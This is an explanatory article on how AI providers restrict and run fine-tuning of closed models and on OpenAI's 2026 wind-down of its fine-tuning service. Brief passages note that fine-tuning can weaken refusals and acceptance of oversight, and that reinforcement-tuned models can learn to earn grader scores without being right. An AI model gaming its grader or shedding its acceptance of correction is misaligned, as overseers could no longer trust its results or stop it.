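# Restricted access to fine-tuning of the most capable closed AI models

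## What does it mean to restrict fine-tuning of a closed model?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private. Customers use these closed models by sending text to the company's servers and getting text back. The companies have also let customers fine-tune copies of some closed models without giving them the weights. OpenAI launched a fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and later reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it.

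A provider can let customers use a closed model without letting them fine-tune it. Customers use a model by sending it requests, which can include long instructions and worked examples. This is called prompting, and it does not change the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights or adds new ones, and providers have restricted it more tightly than ordinary use, especially for their newest models.

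### How a hosted job runs

A fine-tuning job begins with a file of examples. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten and advises starting with fifty good ones. The customer uploads the file and picks a training method and a base model (the released model that the fine-tuned copy starts from).

The provider may then screen the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the best models its customers could fine-tune, describes an automatic scan for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the scan finds material above a set severity, the job stops. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories were at fault and doesn't charge for the job.

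Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Adapter tuning, or parameter-efficient tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Google Cloud says full fine-tuning may produce higher quality on very complex tasks, but it takes more computing power to train and run the tuned copy. Microsoft uses an adapter method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) for the OpenAI models it sells.

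LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. If a layer's weights form a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning can change all of its roughly 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two smaller tables, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The layer then computes with W + BA. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. A provider can keep one copy of the base model running and attach each customer's adapter as requests come in.

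When training ends, the provider tests the fine-tuned model. OpenAI scores it in thirteen categories of harmful output, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts, and blocks it if too many answers in any one category fail. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and doesn't deploy it if it gives harmful answers too often.

A copy that passes stays on the provider's servers. OpenAI returns an identifier, which the customer uses in its requests in place of the base model's name. In Google Cloud's *Quickstart*, the customer retrieves an endpoint, an address to which it can send requests. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, customers using one class of deployment have exclusive use of their tuned model and may delete it at any time, but cannot download it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also stores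 and manages custom models itself, according to its *Encryption of custom models*. Although the customer has paid for the training and supplied the data, it cannot take the copy to a competitor or keep it running after the provider switches it off.

### Supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers that the customer has written or chosen. The sample file in OpenAI's guide has ten lines, each with a question about the weather in an American city and the answer to copy, which is a correctly formatted call to a weather-lookup program with the city's name and the temperature unit filled in. After training on enough such pairs, the model tends to produce the call in that format without instructions. The method suits tasks whose answers have a clear correct form, such as sorting messages into categories or writing in a fixed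 layout.

Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. An example in OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, named after the technique the company uses, marks a full description of the day's weather in San Francisco, with temperatures, as better than the remark that it is not particularly cold. Training shifts the model towards answers like the preferred one. Customers use this to adjust tone and emphasis, where a good answer is easier to recognise than to define.

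Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on its own attempts. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, which can be a rule, a program or another model. The grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In an example from Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the model must put arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9, in order, to make 100. A separate field gives the grader a solution, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9.

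How well this training works depends heavily on the grader. The puzzle has other solutions, such as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 × 8 + 9. A grader that compares the model's text with the stored solution would score this correct answer zero, while a short program that does the arithmetic would accept it. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* warns of the opposite error, in which a model learns to earn high scores without being right.

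Reinforcement tuning works mainly on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Google Cloud notes that its supervised tuning does not train on those steps, whereas reinforcement tuning acts on them directly. Reinforcement tuning also needs less data, typically dozens to a few hundred prompts, compared with hundreds to thousands of examples for the other two methods.

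### Why changes to the weights matter for safety

A model's refusal to explain how to build a weapon comes from training. So does its readiness to accept correction and monitoring from the people who run it. Both behaviors depend on the same weights as its grammar and arithmetic, so further training can alter them, and experiments have shown that it sometimes does. Even a small adapter can alter them, because the product BA has the same shape as W and can change any number in it.

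OpenAI's preference method has a setting called beta, a number between 0 and 2, that controls how closely the fine-tuned copy keeps to the original model's behaviour. A low value gives more weight to the customer's preferences. The setting applies to all behaviour, including both the bland tone that the customer wants to remove and the refusals that the developer wants to keep. OpenAI's tests after training cover thirteen categories of harmful or sensitive content, but none measures whether the copy still accepts oversight, for instance by stopping when told to.

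*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022, University of Oxford) sorts a developer's safeguards into two groups. The first, use controls, govern who may use a system and for what. Some are built into the model, and others are procedural, such as vetting customers. The second, modification and reproduction controls, stop people from altering or rebuilding the system to get around the use controls. Without these, the built-in safeguards are fragile, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to do what its developer had trained it to avoid.

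Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it secret. People can use the system as a tool but never receive enough information to make a modified version. In Shevlane's view, publishing only part of a system does not achieve this, as DialoGPT illustrates. Microsoft researchers worried that this chatbot's replies were often offensive, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either could not use it or found substitute code online and had the complete system. A company that hosts a model can instead allow some uses, forbid others and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

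Hosted fine-tuning applies the same idea to modification. When Shevlane wrote, OpenAI was only planning to offer it for GPT-3, and the proposal was for developers to vet each modification on safety and ethical grounds. The self-serve services that followed rely mostly on automatic scans and tests.

One objection, which Shevlane also raises, is that the developer decides who gets what access and has a commercial interest in the decision. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Companies still largely write their own terms for fine-tuning, however. Shevlane also argues that open release gives each user freedom but no say over how others use the technology. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), a paper on the gap in computing power between universities and industry, favoured structured access as a way for academics to study company models. It also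 raised the question of how to keep such programs from entrenching existing inequalities among researchers, and recommended standard protocols for granting access.

### What a provider can restrict

A provider has five things to restrict: the model, the method, the customer, the channel, and how long a tuned copy stays in service.

OpenAI's *Model optimization* directed new work to GPT-5.6, but the newest models it listed for training were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from April 2025. It allowed supervised and preference tuning for the GPT-4.1 family, and reinforcement tuning only for o4-mini. When limits on models and methods combine like this, a customer may be unable to do supervised fine-tuning of a reasoning model, even if the provider offers supervised fine-tuning for other models and another kind of training for a reasoning model.

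Restrictions on the customer can depend on its history as well as its identity. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never run one. The channel is the company through which the customer buys. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, advertised continued training of those two models "only on Microsoft Foundry", Microsoft's AI platform, and for current customers.

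New customers are most likely to overlook the limit on how long a tuned model stays available. OpenAI shuts down tuned copies together with their base model. It will shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last date for new training jobs, so a copy trained in early January will work for less than two weeks.

### The ladder of access

Restrictions on the customer range from almost nothing to a complete bar.

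| Rung | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|
| Self-serve | Meet published conditions, with no individual approval |
| Spending tier | Pay the provider more than a set amount first |
| Identity check | Prove who it is |
| Application | Describe its intended use and wait for a decision |
| Invitation | Wait for the provider to choose it |
| Custom model program | Contract with the developer's or a partner's staff, who do the training |
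| None | Nothing will help: no customer can train the model |

When access requires nothing stricter than an identity check, a customer can usually tell in advance whether it will qualify. When access requires an application or something stricter, the provider decides whom to approve and puts those customers on an allowlist. A feature can also move between levels of restriction. OpenAI first offered reinforcement fine-tuning to select partners in December 2024, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*. It later opened the feature to verified organizations, meaning customers that have passed its identity check, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*.

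### A hospital that wants discharge notes in house style

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge notes (the summaries doctors write when a patient leaves) in the style of its own doctors. The hospital has thousands of old notes that the model could learn from.

With self-serve access, the hospital removes patients' names from perhaps a thousand notes, pairs each note with the record entries behind it and uploads the file. It could have a tuned copy within hours if the data passes the automatic checks, though notes from a psychiatric ward might fail a scan for self-harm. A spending tier mostly delays access, since a hospital running a small pilot may have to spend more on ordinary use first. An identity check requires documents that a hospital should already have. If passing it also gives access to reinforcement tuning, the hospital will need graders, such as a program that checks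 that each drug on the patient's list appears in the note and a second model that scores the style.

An application is harder because the hospital has to defend its purpose. Shevlane's example of a procedural control is a developer refusing anyone who wants to use a language model for medical diagnosis. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) warns that the company's services are not intended for personalized diagnosis or treatment. Summarising a stay that doctors have already documented is a different task, but discharge notes also contain follow-up plans, so it would help the hospital to explain who reviews them.

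If access is by invitation, the hospital can contact the provider or buy from a software firm that already has access. Microsoft, for example, lists reinforcement tuning of GPT-5 as being in private preview. OpenAI has offered a custom model program in which its own experts and researchers would help build models. A program like that probably suits a national health service or a seller of medical records software better than a single hospital.

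Without access to fine-tuning, the hospital can still put its style into the prompt. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a system that used template prompts with GPT-4 at five London hospitals. In *Decoding Clinician Authorial Style*, Zhao, Alili and colleagues (2026) had models derive a style guide from twenty of a doctor's past summaries. In blind comparisons, doctors preferred drafts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about as often as their own earlier summaries, but they liked GPT-4's drafts less.

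The hospital can also tune an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (Burn, Zwick and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with Mixtral 8×7B at a Swiss hospital. The team trained the model separately for three kinds of case, on 1,028 to 1,920 past notes each, and ran it on two graphics cards inside the hospital. Nine physicians rated the drafts on a scale from 9 to 45. The median score was 33 for the tuned model, 32 for the untuned model with four sample notes in its prompt, and 28 for the untuned model without samples.

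A one-point gain over four sample notes is small, especially since the physicians agreed poorly with one another and the test covered only 30 cases. Tuning made a much bigger difference to how closely the output matched the notes that the hospital's doctors had written. On ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, simple cases scored 0.35 with tuning and 0.21 with the four samples. This result may matter more to a hospital that cares about house style. Running the model in-house also meant that no outside company received the notes or could set a date for retiring the tuned copy.

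## How did OpenAI open fine-tuning of GPT-4-class models, and why is it closing it?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, customers could not fine-tune it. In July the company said it was working on enabling this safely. It opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper model, in August 2023, and in November it began letting a limited group fine-tune GPT-4. By April 2025 it was letting customers fine-tune a new model on the day of its release. In May 2026 it began to close the service. The last self-serve training jobs will start in December 2026, and the last fine-tuned models will stop working on January 14, 2027.

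### GPT-3.5 Turbo and the application program for GPT-4

Many customers tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to shorten their prompts. OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so a company that sends a page of instructions and examples with every request pays for that page every time. A tuned model has already learned most of it. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) features Indeed, a job site that sends people personalized recommendations. Indeed tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain why a job suited someone, and cut the tokens in its prompts by 80%. It went from sending fewer than one million of these messages a month to roughly 20 million.

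In November 2023 OpenAI started an experimental access program for GPT-4 fine-tuning. Eligible organizations could request access through a form in the fine-tuning section of its website. When other customers asked how to become eligible, a support employee replied that only organizations that had actively fine-tuned other models could apply, because fine-tuning GPT-3.5 would be enough for most.

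That condition was awkward for anyone whose task GPT-3.5 could not do. One developer who wanted to train a model to take images and answer in text had the budget but was not eligible, and had no use for GPT-3.5. Admission would not have helped much, since the program covered only text.

Customers who gained access learned that GPT-4 was harder to improve. OpenAI warned in *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* that GPT-4 might need more work before tuning made a meaningful difference, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had shown substantial gains. It gave no scores with this warning, so the size of the gap is unknown, but a smaller gain for GPT-4 is plausible. If a model already gets a format right in 95 cases out of 100, training can fix at most five more, compared with 30 for a model that gets 70 right.

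In April 2024, OpenAI nevertheless predicted that "the vast majority of organizations will develop customized models". It added tools for comparing tuned models side by side and for saving a copy of a model after each pass through the training data. An earlier copy is useful if later passes make the model memorize its examples. OpenAI also expanded its custom model program.

### GPT-4o opens to every paying customer

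OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning on August 20, 2024, after a short period in the experimental program and tests with a few trusted partners. Any developer on a paid usage tier could now fine-tune it, with no application or minimum spending. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), this was one of the features developers had requested most. To attract developers, OpenAI gave every organization one million free training tokens a day until September 23. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, was open on the same terms, with two million free tokens a day.

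The new offer differed from the old one as much in price as in access. Fine-tuning GPT-4 cost $90 per million training tokens, and running the tuned model cost $45 per million input tokens and $90 per million output tokens. For GPT-4o, the prices were $25 for training, $3.75 for input and $15 for output.

Training on 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes through the data, costs $270 with GPT-4 and $75 with GPT-4o. Sending the tuned model a million requests, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 200 of output, costs $63,000 with GPT-4 and $6,750 with GPT-4o. For most applications, the running cost decides whether a tuned model is worth having, and few could have justified paying $63,000.

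OpenAI advertised tuned GPT-4o as twice as fast as tuned GPT-4, three times cheaper to train and more than ten times cheaper to run. The last figure holds only when a customer sends more than eight tokens for every token it gets back, because input became twelve times cheaper but output only six times. That ratio is common in sorting and extraction, where the model reads a long document and returns a few words, but unusual in writing tasks.

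OpenAI continuously ran automatic safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them, rather than vetting the customers. In July 2023, it had made opening GPT-4 to fine-tuning conditional on doing so safely, and these measures were its response.

Two of the partners had done well on public benchmarks. Cosine tuned GPT-4o on records of software engineers at work for its programming assistant, Genie. Genie solved 43.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best result at the time. On the full SWE-bench it scored 30.08%, against a previous record of 19.27%. Distyl, which builds AI systems for large companies, came first on BIRD-SQL, a test of turning plain questions into database queries, with 71.83% to the next system's 70.37%.

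It is hard to tell how much of these results came from tuning. Genie and Distyl's system both combined the model with a lot of other software, and OpenAI gave no scores for the same systems with an untuned GPT-4o. Distyl's lead was also narrow, and the runner-up used a much smaller model. Still, the results show that tuned copies of OpenAI's leading general model could compete at the top of difficult benchmarks in 2024, which is a stronger case for tuning than tidier formatting would be.

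### GPT-4.1, and the models that never joined the list

OpenAI kept adding fine-tuning methods and models for almost another year. It added preference tuning in December 2024, starting with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On April 14, 2025, it released GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and opened both to supervised fine-tuning the same day. According to The Decoder, on May 7 OpenAI opened supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest and fastest model in the family, and reinforcement tuning of o4-mini. On June 4, it extended preference tuning to all three GPT-4.1 models.

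Customers got fine-tuning access sooner with each generation. They waited almost eight months after GPT-4's release for a program that most of them could not enter. They waited about three months for GPT-4o, and they could fine-tune GPT-4.1 as soon as it was released.

Even while OpenAI's fine-tuning service was growing, it did not cover every model the company sold. Customers could use GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced in February 2025 as its largest and most capable chat model, but they could not fine-tune it. OpenAI announced GPT-4.5's retirement on the day it released GPT-4.1.

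OpenAI released GPT-5 in three sizes on August 7, 2025, but did not add any of them to its public list of models open to fine-tuning. Reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 remained limited to selected customers. OpenAI then released GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 without offering fine-tuning for them.

GPT-6 has not changed this. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on September 3, 2026, and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22. Up to November 5, OpenAI's *Changelog* recorded new tools, prices and speed settings for these models but no way for customers to train them. It also recorded two specialized versions, one for biology and one for computer security, which OpenAI trains itself and makes available only to organizations it approves.

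### The closing schedule

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told customers that it was winding down its fine-tuning platform, exactly a year after it had last added new base models. It closed the service to one group of customers at a time.

| Date | Who can no longer start a training job |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never run fine-tuning |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days |
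| January 6, 2027, since moved to December 15, 2026 | Everyone else |

In 2023, OpenAI required organizations to have a record of fine-tuning other models before applying to fine-tune GPT-4, and by 2026 it required a fine-tuning record to continue fine-tuning any of its models.

Customers who had read the notice could easily meet the July condition. Sixty days before July 2 was May 3, so any organization that used its tuned model after hearing the news kept its access. The rule mainly affected organizations that had stopped using their models. For example, a tax adviser who used a tuned model only until the April filing deadline would have lost the ability to retrain it for the following year.

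OpenAI also stopped adding new models and features to the service during the wind-down. It then brought the final cutoff forward by 22 days, from January 6 to December 15, according to *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist from the technology site Digital Matters. Models that customers have already trained will keep running for now.

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027, along with every tuned version of them. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models, and that it did not explain the shorter notice. Because the deadline for training is now earlier, a model tuned on the last permitted day will work for thirty days instead of eight,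 which spares some customers from paying for a model they could barely use.

An earlier round of shutdowns had already taken place. On October 23, 2026 OpenAI shut down the tuned versions of six models:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo
- GPT-4
- GPT-4.1 nano
- o4-mini
- babbage-002
- davinci-002

The last two are small models from 2023 that continue text rather than chat. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 came from the experimental program.

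Customers who got access early had much longer to recover what they had spent. The table shows the longest time a fine-tuned copy of each model could have been in service.

| Base model | Opened to training | Tuned copies stop | Longest possible service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | August 2023 | October 23, 2026 | about 38 months |
| GPT-4 | November 2023, by application | October 23, 2026 | about 35 months |
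| GPT-4o | August 20, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | about 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-4.1 nano | May 7, 2025 | October 23, 2026 | about 17 months |
| o4-mini (reinforcement only) | May 7, 2025 | October 23, 2026 | about 17 months |

The two sets of dates made planning difficult. A customer with a tuned GPT-4.1 nano knew from April 2026 that it would stop working in October. An obvious response was to retrain on GPT-4.1 mini, which had no end date yet. On October 7, Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) still described a window of about ten weeks, ending at the January cutoff, for moving a tuned model to a supported base. A week later OpenAI gave the remaining bases an end date too, so anyone who had just paid to retrain on one of them would get only three months of use from the new model.

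### Why a tuned copy ends with its base model

The identifier of a fine-tuned model contains the name of its base model. In OpenAI's example, "ft:gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14:openai::BTz2REMH", that name is "gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14", the exact version of GPT-4.1 nano that the customer trained.

The link is partly technical, because an adapter does nothing without the base model's weights and the provider cannot move it to a newer model. The new model's tables of weights may have different dimensions, so the adapter would not fit. Even if the dimensions match, the adapter's numbers were trained to correct the old model's weights and would change the new model's weights in arbitrary ways. The customer can still carry over its file of examples, but the file is useful only if the customer can train a newer model on it.

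To keep adapters working, a provider must therefore keep the base model loaded on its servers. This adds little cost while thousands of other customers use the same base, but once they have moved to newer models, the provider would be running the old one only for the tuned copies. Copies made by full fine-tuning contain all their own weights, so they could run without the base, but each would take up as much memory as a complete model.

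A provider has these reasons to shut tuned copies down, but it doesn't have to. In August and November 2023 OpenAI retired several base models and told customers that tuned versions were "not affected by this deprecation", though nobody could make new ones. Both statements were still on its page of retirement dates in October 2026, a few entries away from the list of tuned models it was about to shut down. Digital Matters warned that a customer looking for reassurance could easily find the wrong rule.

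Tuned models can remain available after their base models are withdrawn. OpenAI withdrew the base models babbage-002 and davinci-002 on September 28, 2026, but set the end date for their tuned versions 25 days later, on October 23. Microsoft has also promised to keep tuned models running for a time after it retires their base models.

OpenAI's wording left customers unsure when their models would stop working. In its May notice, it promised to disable fine-tuned models only when it "deprecated" their base model. But OpenAI defines a model as deprecated from the day it announces the model's retirement, not the day the model stops working. Taken literally, the notice meant that fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 would have stopped working on October 14. In practice they keep running until the shutdown, and OpenAI used "retires" instead in its later notice.

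When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in 2024, it told customers that tuned models "remain entirely under your control". The phrase appeared in a passage on data privacy. It was fair as a promise that nobody else would see or use the data, but it gave customers no say over how long their models would exist.

### The reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, and *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the main passage. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier ones at following instructions and formats. It said prompt-based approaches were "now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passage does not mention safety, which had been the condition for opening GPT-4 to fine-tuning.

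The email marked a quick change of position. In a 2025 report on AI in business, OpenAI had made fine-tuning one of its seven lessons for companies, comparing an ordinary model to an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

OpenAI's arguments about quality, price and demand are not equally well supported. The quality argument fits what OpenAI had seen with GPT-4, where a stronger base model left less for fine-tuning to improve. But it is a claim about typical tasks, and customers had had little time to test it on their own, since GPT-5.5 reached developers on April 24, thirteen days before the notice.

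Since May, the evidence on price has moved in OpenAI's favour. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Indeed cut its prompt length by 80% through tuning. If a customer did the same with a 5,000-token prompt and needed 300 tokens of output, a million requests to a tuned GPT-4o would cost $8,250. With GPT-6 Luna and the full-length prompt, they would cost $650.

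Luna is a reasoning model, so customers also pay for its intermediate steps. If these come to 1,000 tokens per request, the total rises to $1,150, still about a seventh of the cost of the tuned model. Prompt caching lowers the total further. OpenAI stores its processing of a passage that a customer sends repeatedly, and charges Luna customers a tenth of the usual input price to reuse it. Tuning used to save customers the cost of long instructions, but that cost is now very small.

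The comparison makes OpenAI's argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Tuned copies of the smaller models were much cheaper to run than a tuned GPT-4o, so customers who used them stand to save less. Luna also came out more than four months after the email. In May, one developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* complained that prices for OpenAI's new models had risen sharply in 2026.

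Luna's speed is more doubtful. Digital Matters cautions that because Luna reasons by default, it can answer more slowly than the models it replaces and can break older software written for those models. OpenAI has since introduced something closer to a substitute for one common use of fine-tuning, the Decisions API, which uses Luna to answer set questions about a text or image in a fixed form. OpenAI says it is ten times faster than its standard service. It became generally available on October 22, the day before the tuned copies of GPT-4.1 nano stopped working. Customers can write the questions but cannot train the model that answers them.

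The claim about demand is the hardest to assess. OpenAI published usage figures in 2024, but it gave none in the part of the email that Sawers quotes. Demand for fine-tuning may well have fallen, but OpenAI's own choices would have contributed, because it had not made a new model available for fine-tuning in a year. A customer in early 2026 had to choose between fine-tuning a model from April 2025 and using a far better one without fine-tuning. Choosing the better model does not show that the customer had no wish to fine-tune it.

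Microsoft's experience suggests that some demand for fine-tuning remained. When the company extended training for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in February 2026, davevoutila wrote that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two models. Hundreds of customers is few for a company of Microsoft's size, so the figures are consistent with a service that few customers want but those few use heavily.

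OpenAI gave a separate reason for retiring the older base models. In an April 2026 email, reproduced in the forum post *Deprecation notice*, it said it wanted to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. The closure of fine-tuning may have been part of the same effort to simplify. On June 3 OpenAI announced the end of three more developer products: a tool for building agents, a store of reusable prompts and a platform for testing models. The prompt store supported the approach OpenAI was recommending instead of fine-tuning, so a shift in technique can't fully explain the closures.

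### What commentators and customers made of it

Outsiders gave other explanations. Rinat Abdullin, who runs the AI consultancy BitGN, argued that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both sellers and buyers, compared with better prompts, tools and quality control. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, thought the market had split. In his view, a few firms with their own research teams, such as the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Devin, train models more than ever, while everyone else improves the software around the model. Sawers, who quotes both, writes for Tessl, which also sells such software. All three have a commercial interest in the view that most of the work is now in the software around the model, though it may still be correct.

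Sawers also connects the closure to a 2023 remark by Jeremy Howard, a pioneer of fine-tuning language models, that he still did not know how to fine-tune them properly. Howard advised replacing fine-tuning with continued pre-training, meaning further training on large amounts of ordinary text. OpenAI has withdrawn fine-tuning without offering continued pre-training to self-serve customers.

Some customers suspected a shortage of computing power. One wrote that OpenAI seemed to have given up on fine-tuning until it had "some Stargates up and running", a reference to its data center project. In another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer guessed that the company was saving money and said the change damaged the main appeal of its services. Neither offered any evidence other than the closure.

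Much of the anger was about wasted work. One developer asked whether the money and computing time put into a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be lost when OpenAI retired the base model, as they will be in January. Another expected six months' notice of the retirement, but OpenAI gave three.

Others said prompting could not replace fine-tuning. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who used a tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters reported that a prompt combined with retrieval, where software finds relevant documents and adds them to the request, could not keep a personality consistent. A developer who used a tuned GPT-4.1 nano for fast classification was sure that GPT-5 nano, the replacement OpenAI then suggested, would get the categories wrong without fine-tuning.

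The customers complaining on the forum have the most to lose, and none of them published a comparison. But their complaints describe the kinds of task where OpenAI's argument is weakest. Newer models follow instructions well, so a prompt can specify a format, but a consistent character or a company's own way of sorting its cases may be easier to show in a few hundred examples than to describe.

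## Why were reasoning models mostly kept out of supervised fine-tuning?

Some of the customers who objected to OpenAI's closure wanted to train a model on a few hundred examples of a character or a way of sorting cases. OpenAI could have let them do this with a newer, better model, but the newer models are reasoning models, and it never opened supervised fine-tuning of those to customers. Similarly, Microsoft offers supervised fine-tuning for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families but only reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini and GPT-5, according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*.

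The best-supported explanation is that customers' examples usually contain answers without the steps that lead to them. Training on such examples can teach a reasoning model to skip its reasoning. Google lets customers train its reasoning models this way despite the risk, so the problem does not make supervised tuning impossible.

### The missing reasoning trace

Suppose a customer wants a model that plans supplies for clinics. One training example is a question about a clinic that sees 14 patients an hour for six hours, then 9 an hour for four hours. If 15% of the patients need a blood test, how many tests does the clinic need? The customer's file gives only the answer, 18.

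An untuned reasoning model would first write something like 14 × 6 = 84, 9 × 4 = 36, 84 + 36 = 120, and 15% of 120 = 18. These lines are its reasoning trace. A language model writes one token at a time, using its earlier tokens as input. Once it has written 120, it can work from that number instead of solving the whole problem at once.

Supervised training adjusts the weights to make each token of the example answer more likely, given the text before it. In the customer's example, "18" comes straight after the question, so training makes "18" more likely where the model would have written "14 × 6", and makes that first step less likely.

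The same point in symbols, for a question q, an answer a and a trace t, is:

P(a | q) = Σ P(t | q) × P(a | q, t)

The sum runs over all the traces the model might write, including an empty one. A reasoning model is accurate because it usually writes a useful trace, which makes the right answer very likely. The customer's example has an empty trace, so training on it raises the chance of a right answer without steps, but also the chance that the model writes no steps.

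In a file of 1,000 such examples, the answers vary but the steps are always missing, so answering immediately is the easiest habit for the model to learn. Suppose the untuned model solves 95% of the problems with steps and 50% without them, and training raises its score without steps to 70%. If the tuned model has stopped writing steps, the customer has paid for a model that solves 70% of the problems instead of 95%.

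The customer can't easily add reasoning steps to its training examples. Developers often hide the full reasoning traces of closed models, so the customer can't copy them. Its staff could write the steps, but at ten minutes per problem, 1,000 problems would take about 167 hours. Steps that suit a person also may not work best for the model.

Some tasks barely need the steps. A model that sorts emails into five folders may do as well without them.

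### Training on the model's own attempts

Reinforcement fine-tuning can use the same questions and answers as supervised fine-tuning. In April, Microsoft (2026) showed customers how to convert a supervised example in which the model learns to reply "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The customer moves "Paris" to a separate field for the grader, so the example ends with the question. The model then has to produce the reasoning steps and the answer itself.

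Suppose the model makes four attempts at the clinic question. One reaches the correct answer, 18, another leaves out the second shift and gets 12.6, and the other two contain arithmetic errors. Google's service scores attempts from −1 to 1, so the correct one might get 1 and the others −1, for an average of −0.5. A common version of the method subtracts the average from each score, so the correct attempt counts for +1.5 and each wrong one for −0.5. Training then makes the whole correct attempt more likely, including the line 84 + 36 = 120, and the wrong attempts less likely.

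Microsoft tracks the average number of reasoning tokens during each reinforcement fine-tuning job, and notes that a model may learn to earn the same score with fewer tokens or a higher score with more. Supervised examples without reasoning traces only push the model to use fewer tokens.

In reinforcement tuning, a model learns nothing from a question if all four of its attempts fail, because they all get the same score. The method can also reward bad reasoning when guessing is easy, since a model that reasons wrongly about a yes-or-no question will still be right about half the time. Microsoft therefore recommends it for subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and physics, where experts would agree on the answer and the model already has some ability.

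In its April guide, Microsoft told customers not to use reinforcement tuning for style or tone, and suggested prompting or supervised tuning instead. But it did not offer supervised tuning for OpenAI's closed reasoning models, so a hospital that wanted discharge notes in its house style could train an older OpenAI model or write a prompt for a newer one.

Google is more optimistic. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* recommends the method for creative writing, provided that the customer can score the results well. A small experiment somewhat supports Microsoft's caution. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes training o4-mini to write jokes on 300 topics, with another model scoring their relevance and humour. The scores rose only slightly, and Greenblatt did not find the jokes very funny. This is weak evidence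 because the run had not finished and the topics were all related to AI.

### Access at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2024 as a research program. It invited research institutions, universities and businesses to apply, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Launches Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Research Program on Day Two of Presentation Series* (2024). OpenAI demonstrated the method on o1-mini, a small reasoning model. After training, o1-mini identified genes with up to 45% accuracy and beat the larger, more expensive o1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils reinforcement fine-tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains*.

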